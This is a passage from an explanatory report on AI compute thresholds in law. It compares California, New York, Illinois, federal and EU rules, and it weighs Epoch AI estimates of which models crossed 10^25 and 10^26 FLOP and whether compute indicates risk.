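| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | By a new state law, after yearly reports from the emergency management agency |

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost $104 million to $208 million, so in 2024 nearly the same models met both tests.

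The compute and cost thresholds would soon have diverged. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a model that cost $100 million to train with 10^26 operations in mid-2024 would need about 2 × 10^26 operations to cost as much in the second half of 2026. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective threshold automatically. It would also have limited the state agency, because only legislators could change the $100 million figure. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a model costing $10 million to $20 million would still have been exempt. The committee presented this as a safeguard for smaller developers.

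SB 53 replaced the test based on a model's cost with one based on the company's revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so a developer with large sales of other products can exceed the threshold even if it earns little from AI. A start-up with almost no sales is exempt from the additional duties even if it has raised billions from investors. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

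The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. When Wiener rewrote the bill in the summer of 2025, it had a compute threshold but no dollar amount, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists an increase in the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

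New York's RAISE Act first relied on developers' training costs and later adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, if their training compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Because $5 million buys roughly 2.4 to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, the original act covered some models far below 10^26. The amended definition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions only foundation models above 10^26.

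Illinois copied the definitions but added to the duties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each of the three state laws applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use, wherever the company is based.

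### What the states count

The state laws are clearer than the 2023 order about training after the main run. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule left unclear whether developers had to add the compute from later reinforcement learning to the pre-training total. SB 53 requires developers to include it, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and so do the laws of New York and Illinois.

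The Illinois definition doesn't mention synthetic data, which the EU's recital includes in the total. It also has no separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. SB 1047 had one, at 30% of the main threshold, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports a $10 million test for such projects in the final bill. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which suggests that the company itself must have used more than 10^26 operations. But the total includes "the original training run" without specifying whose run it was, so a company that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model can't be completely sure that it falls outside the definition.

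### The veto and the replies to it

SB 1047 would have made developers write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom said the key question was whether to base regulation on "the cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

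He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or in critical decisions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* quotes his objection that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

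No change to the 10^26 threshold could have satisfied both complaints, because covering dangerous small models would have widened the bill and exempting harmless uses of large models would have narrowed it.

The point about small models is strongest for biology. The June version of SB 1047 lacked the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models, so a protein model trained with a hundred times that much compute would have been exempt.

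In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi agreed that Newsom had identified the key question but framed the choice differently. In his view, a state could require developers to build the most capable future models safely, or it could let them build unsafe ones and add restrictions afterwards. This is a good reply to the complaint about uses, though it doesn't answer the one about small models. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not announce a high-risk application, so a rule based on declared uses would miss the cases SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

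California's legislators later conceded that point in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that the state might then need further legislation.

SB 53 did little about either complaint. It kept 10^26, and its duties do not depend on what customers do with a model. Newsom signed it anyway, probably because it required much less of developers. The June version of SB 1047 had fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation, or up to $10 million for a $100 million model. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million and sets no safety standard for models. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Heim and Koessler had argued that a measure as crude as compute should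 trigger only light duties, and SB 53 is much closer to that advice than SB 1047 was.

### Why legislators kept 10^26

California took the number from the federal order. The best evidence is SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster, which repeats the order's figures for computing and network speed and its unusual phrase "transitively connected". The bill left out the order's condition that all the machines be in one data centre.

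Legislators and their staff gave a few other reasons, most of which support a high threshold in general. In 2024, the Assembly committee wrote that SB 1047 was for models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The White House had the same aim in 2023. But when the committee defended the bill as not onerous, it relied on the $100 million test, not 10^26.

Cost came up again the following year, when a statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 described the companies above 10^26 as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on the most advanced models, so the bill would affect only companies with plenty of money. The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation had made a similar argument in its footnote on the $100 million cost of such a run. This argument explains why a threshold of 10^23 would have been unpopular, but not why the threshold was exactly 10^26, since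 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would also have limited the law to rich companies.

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 justified the use of compute on the grounds that progress in AI came mostly from scaling, so the frontier models "at any given point in time" were generally those that took the most computing power to train. That reasoning weighs against a fixed threshold if training compute keeps growing, and the same analysis cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much compute as models did in 2023. A hundred times the estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^27 operations, or 20 times the threshold.

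After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Assembly committee referred legislators to it on the difficulties of defining a frontier model. The statement in the Legislature's analysis credits the experts with recommending that officials be able to adjust the law's scope, but not with 10^26. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended the number, which shows that it had prominent supporters outside government but not where they got it.

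The simplest explanation for New York and Illinois using 10^26 is that California already had a law that did. New York amended its act to match, and the Daily Herald reported that Illinois modelled SB 315 on the other two. When he signed it, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same compute threshold and $500 million revenue test for all three states. A company can therefore add up its operations once to see whether it meets the compute threshold in each of them. A fourth state that preferred 5 × 10^25 would have to explain why it needed a different number, which it could avoid by copying the existing one.

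Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Her argument supports having safety rules, but it would fit almost any threshold.

The purpose of 10^26 had meanwhile changed. In October 2023, the White House wanted a threshold above every existing model. By 2025, the statement in support of SB 53 described companies that "have trained" a model with 10^26 operations. Because the largest models had grown, the same threshold now identified the leading companies, which is closer to what European negotiators wanted from 10^25.

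### From a temporary number to a fixed one

The White House had intended 10^26 as a stopgap that the Commerce Department could replace without asking Congress. State legislators have made the threshold harder to change. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed that provision in September 2025.

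California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model (Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*), but only the Legislature can adopt a change (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). In Illinois, the emergency management agency may include recommendations in its annual reports, which begin in 2029. A separate Illinois bill would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions, but it had stalled by May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*).

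It makes sense to leave the decision to legislators, because the threshold determines who has to obey the law and an agency that could lower it could keep expanding its authority. But legislatures are slow, and Reason Foundation doubts that the department will be able to persuade California's legislature. The foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 2 × 10^25 by January 2027, when the first Californian recommendations are due. At the faster rate used earlier, a doubling every nine months, it would take about 5 × 10^24.

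### The federal order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In May, companies including Google and Microsoft agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

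The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) calculates.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
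3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. SiliconANGLE reported that an earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, so the shorter period may have been one of the few late changes.

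Testing does what Newsom had asked for in 2024, at least for one kind of danger. The threshold depends on how well a model can hack, so it would cover a small model that could break into a power company's network, however little compute its developer had used, but not a huge model with poor hacking skills. Better algorithms therefore don't weaken it. The NSA director can also change the threshold at any time, without waiting for a legislature.

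The main disadvantage of capability tests is that a model must exist before anyone can test it. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations can tell in advance that the state laws will apply. The 2023 order would have required it to describe its plans and its protection against attackers at that stage. The June order allows tests of unfinished models, but much of the training must come first, and reinforcement learning may add abilities after the test. Someone could also steal the model before its developer learns whether it qualifies.

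Capability tests can also miss an ability. A high score proves that the model has it, but a low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. Counting operations has its own ambiguities, but a developer can do it alone and compare the total with a published threshold. Under the federal policy, the tests are classified and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", so a company can't be sure whether its model is covered without asking.

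The order's tests are also narrower than the state laws. They cover cyber capabilities, while the states' definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with biological and other weapons and models that evade human control. The 30 days of access come before a release to partners, so the order gives the government no set time to examine a model that a company uses only internally. But Illinois requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

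Companies deciding whether to take part will weigh the chance that early government approval might reassure customers against a month's delay, which could be expensive in a competitive market. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release schedules, and said the voluntary framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* noted that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who would get a powerful model before their competitors.

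The state laws use both compute thresholds and capability tests. Illinois uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue to determine which companies need a safety plan. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company sets those capability thresholds itself, whereas the NSA director sets them under the June order.

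Illinois will also let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own law if that rule is about as strict on incident reports and independent audits. The June order requires neither, so taking part in the federal tests would not exempt a developer from the Illinois law.

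## Which models crossed the lines, and whether compute still indicates risk

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models whose training probably reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The duties tied to that threshold did not begin to apply until August 2025. Only one of the models, xAI's Grok-3, was clearly above the American threshold of 10^26. It came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order that had set that threshold, so no company is known to have released a model above it while the order was in force.

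### The models above each threshold

GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 operations, in March 2023. By the time European negotiators settled on that threshold in December, developers had announced three others on Epoch AI's list: GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This is consistent with the short list that law professor Philipp Hacker gave that month. Eighteen months later, the total had reached 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Mistral, which had made two, was the only developer from the EU.

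The count is approximate. Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough chips to train a model above the threshold, and searched leaderboards for other models that scored as well as those known to be above it. It then estimated each model's compute from what the developer had disclosed. Nine of the 33 estimates are "high-precision". Eight models have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because they performed well and their developers had enough hardware. For Google's video generator Veo 2, the main evidence was that people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

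Six of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could put them on the wrong side of the threshold. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the estimate for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used 10^25 FLOP according to its developer. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

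Grok-3 is a much clearer case, with estimated training compute of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's. A run of that size normally takes months, so part of it probably took place while the order still required companies to report ongoing training. Whether xAI reported it is not public. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, is at 6.4 × 10^25. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

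Nobody can say with much confidence how many models are above either threshold now. Epoch AI's list runs only to mid-2025, and the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 have mostly not disclosed their training compute. For 10^26, the best substitute is a projection from May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the speed that a dollar buys and how long runs last.
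2. Assume that other models will use various fractions of that amount, in roughly the same pattern as since 2010.
3. Estimate how many notable models developers will release each year, and count how many would exceed the threshold.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
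| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with the compute used for the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. The projection leaves out models that companies never announce. It counts a model and its later versions once if they share a main training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, count as one.

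In the same scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest run. By then, a threshold that once covered only the few most advanced models would cover more than 200, most of them far from the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle that many models or raise the threshold over time.

The European indicator for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, already covers many more models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above it, and considered only 156 of them notable.

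### Two forecasts from March 2024

In March 2024, shortly before the AI Act became law, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected. He estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, and he thought many companies had already spent more than that. He added that governments would need to hire people who could interpret the test results for all these models.

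In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still counted only "a handful of companies" that made models with systemic risk, though it added that this could change. Its cost estimate for a training run at the threshold was well above Clark's.

Clark was right about the number of models, which rose from about four at the time of the deal to 33 by mid-2025. The evidence on companies is weaker. Twelve companies is more than a handful, but three of them made most of the models, and some of the others may never have offered theirs in the EU. Clark gave no figure, so his forecast can't be scored exactly. He also guessed that Mistral Large had cost more than $10 million to train, and named it as a European model that the threshold might catch. Epoch AI later estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold.

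The other forecast, in CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), extended the trends in training compute and cost from GPT-4 onwards. Scharre expected a model to reach 10^26 operations in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million. The first model known to have reached that level came out about a year later.

Scharre's assumption that the compute used for the largest models doubled every seven months held up better than his predicted date. At that rate, compute would grow from the GPT-4 estimate to 10^26 in about 16 months, or two and a quarter doublings, and to Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 in another 15 months. That leads to spring 2025, and Grok-3 came out slightly earlier. xAI went far past the threshold in one step, and no other company is known to have passed it narrowly in 2024. He had warned that the actual date would depend on the plans and chip supply of the few companies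 able to train such a model.

He was further off on the cost of a leading model. His trend implied that training a frontier model would cost about $280 million in 2024 and $650 million in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice the figure for GPT-4. A company could therefore compete for the lead in 2024 without using much more training compute than GPT-4 had.

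### Whether more compute means more danger

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concluded that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. That same year, Heim and Koessler defended compute as the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look.

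Their case depends on three links of unequal strength: more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and greater capability makes it more dangerous.

The link between compute and prediction error is the best supported, because scaling laws have held over a very wide range of model sizes. But each law describes models built in a similar way from similar data. Hooker pointed out that small new models often beat much larger old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 22 times as many parameters.

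Comparing parameters exaggerates the difference in training compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. That difference is still large, and better data and methods have to account for it. Heim and Koessler propose updating the threshold to keep up with such improvements. Sastry and colleagues argued that the largest runs also benefit from better methods.

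Training compute predicts a model's error more reliably than error predicts its capabilities. Hooker argued that researchers can forecast a model's average error much better than they can forecast particular skills, including dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler could reply that a regulator choosing which models to test needs only a rough estimate of each model's overall capability.

Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, which would be impossible if the two were unrelated. Most of its estimates were off by a factor of between 1.1 and 5. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which it estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the model had actually taken 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI also had to leave out models that used compute less efficiently than the Llama 3 family, and it did not try the method on reasoning models. So compute is a fair guide to general ability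 among models of the same type and period, but a poor one across types or over several years.

The link between capability and risk is the weakest. A more capable general-purpose model can do more things that might cause harm, so Heim and Koessler think it deserves more attention. How much harm a model causes also depends on who can use it, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets can defend themselves. For example, removing the safety training from Llama 2 made the model easier to misuse but hardly changed its total training compute.

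Heim and Koessler recognise these weaknesses, so they defend compute only as a first filter. A first filter has to catch most of the dangerous models for closer inspection, and it can include some harmless ones if inspection is cheap. To measure danger, compute would also have to rank models correctly, and a given increase in compute would have to mean a predictable increase in risk. Grok-3 took 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, but nobody claims that this makes it 22 times as dangerous.

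A compute filter is most useful when the regulator knows little about the risks. Scharre wrote in 2024 that the risks of models above 10^26 were "entirely unknown", and that the government would gradually learn more about them from the reports required by the American order. The order required little beyond these reports, so a crude filter was good enough. The AI Act attaches heavier duties to its threshold, so part of Hooker's case is stronger against the European law. If compute is a poor guide to risk, the developer of a harmless model may have to do a lot of unnecessary work.

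Heim and Koessler's defence works less well for dangerous models below the threshold. They would add other criteria as the technology changes, and Hooker also wanted compute to be one part of a broader index of risk.

Hooker also suggested replacing fixed thresholds with ones that move with the models developers are releasing. Under Epoch AI's projections, a rule for models within a factor of ten of the year's largest training run would cover about 11 notable models in 2030 in the median scenario, but from 3 to 56 in the other two. The regulator's workload would be manageable if the median is about right. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its competitors were training. The regulator would also need reliable compute figures for those competitors' runs, and companies increasingly keep such figures secret.

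### How training has changed

Better algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold. Scharre estimated that algorithmic efficiency for language models doubled every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. Reason Foundation, in its article on California's law, used a doubling time of 16 months. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in October 2026 to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order.

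| Estimate | Time for efficiency to double | Compute needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, fastest | 5.3 months | 9 × 10^23 |
| Scharre, central | 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Scharre, slowest | 13 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Reason Foundation | 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The highest of these figures is more than 20 times the lowest, so a regulator who wanted to adjust the threshold by formula would have to choose among very different results. But all of them are far below 10^26, and two are also below the European threshold. If 10^26 operations were enough to create a dangerous model in 2023, a developer could probably create an equally dangerous one today with far fewer operations.

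The AI Act and the state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid a threshold by moving compute to later stages of training. But two models with the same total may now have had very different mixes of pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the total predicts less reliably what a model can do.

Compute used after training doesn't count toward the thresholds. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often do better when they use more compute to work on a problem for longer before answering. The same trained model can therefore be more capable for a customer who pays for more compute.

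Small reasoning models can outdo older, larger models at mathematics and programming, which adds to the case for a lower threshold. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But lowering the threshold would only partly solve the problem. It would also cover many ordinary small models, and it would still not count the compute people use to run a model.

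GPT-5 is probably an exception to the usual pattern, in which the best model is the one with the most training compute. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI has estimated that it probably took less compute to train. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got more improvement for its money by doing more post-training on a smaller model than it would have by pre-training a larger one. A legal threshold of 6 × 10^25 operations, just below the estimate for GPT-4.5, would have covered that model but might well have missed the more capable GPT-5.

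GPT-4.5 was below the US threshold of 10^26 operations, so GPT-5, which used less training compute, was too. GPT-5 was also very probably still above the EU threshold of 10^25, which would put both models on the same side of each threshold. However, the decrease shows that a threshold set very close to the leading models can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. One such case does not show that compute has stopped mattering, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's later models to use more training compute again.

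The arguments for a higher threshold are that training costs are falling and the number of models is growing. Scharre expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall from $155 million in 2024 to about $30 million in 2029 as chips improved. More companies could then afford to cross the threshold, including some whose models are well behind the best. If regulators can examine only a few models closely, they may want to focus on the largest.

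As Sastry and colleagues pointed out, moving the threshold to meet one set of arguments makes the other problem worse. Scharre offered a reason to keep it at 10^26. He projected that the largest models would reach about 10^28 operations by the late 2020s. At his central rate of algorithmic progress, it would then take about five more years before anyone could match those models with only 10^26. A fixed threshold would therefore give regulators some control over the spread of abilities that don't yet exist. He thought the cost of training at the threshold would stay in the tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s, so relatively few developers would have to comply. Epoch AI's later projection of more than 200 models by 2030 makes it less certain that the number of developers would stay small, although one company can train many models.

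### The dispute over raising 10^25

Debate over revising a threshold has been most active in Europe, where the Commission can change it without a new law. Google and Mistral both objected to the planned rules during the negotiations.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. A better-targeted threshold could let officials concentrate on the models that worry them most, so people can support a revision without wanting fewer safety rules.

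Epoch AI's figures show what Mistral stood to gain or lose. The table counts the 25 models on Epoch's list that had a numerical estimate of training compute in mid-2025. The other eight, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no estimate and could be above any of these levels.

| Possible threshold (FLOP) | Models estimated at or above it | Mistral's models among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 |
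| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Mistral Large 2 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | None |
| 10^26 | 2 | None |

Doubling the threshold would have removed more than a third of these models, because many were close to the line. Raising it to 10^26 would have left only Grok-3 and, if the speculative estimate is right, Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.5 and every version of GPT-4 with a compute estimate would have fallen below the threshold.

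Raising the threshold to 10^26 would nevertheless have kept it in about the same place relative to the largest models. When the negotiators made their deal in December 2023, the largest model on the list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 was a fifth of the maximum. Fourteen months later the largest was Grok-3, and a fifth of its training compute was 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 10^26 that the Council had proposed and then abandoned.

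The European Commission's stated purpose for the threshold also suggests that any change would be an increase. In its published answers, the Commission says it may update the number so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", by changing the value, adding more thresholds or both. Additional thresholds might let it keep some duties at 10^25 and reserve the heaviest for larger models, though the Commission has not explained what it has in mind.

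The Commission has been slow to decide. It was due to tell member states' representatives about its plans at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU technology law. The AI part of that effort, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and reduced paperwork for smaller companies.

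Meanwhile, the Commission had postponed some related work. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from early 2026 gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models as posing systemic risk. The headline of a LexisNexis legal summary, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. It was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt the postponed measures that year.

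Officials would have good reason to work on the threshold and designation together, because if the European Commission raises the threshold, designation becomes the only way to apply the stricter duties to a dangerous model that falls below it. The Commission says it can consider a model's test results, number of users and access to tools when it designates one. It could use these criteria to designate a small reasoning model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, but someone has to examine the model first.

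In April 2026, when the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months and that the Commission would be able to enforce the rules from August. He described the problem as a conflict between keeping the law up to date and keeping it predictable. A company that had planned a training run around one threshold would not welcome a lower one halfway through.

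There was still no sign of a new threshold in late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Board discussed recent technological developments on 18 November, but does not mention a change. A decision to replace the threshold would have been major news for the newsletter's readers, so the omission suggests that none had been made, though it is weak evidence about what officials may be preparing.

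By then, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents involving their models. Several civil society groups, including The Future Society, which in 2023 had argued for a threshold of 10^24, wrote to EU leaders calling for full enforcement of the existing rules. Uuk reports that they were concerned about how much the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a developer says it used.
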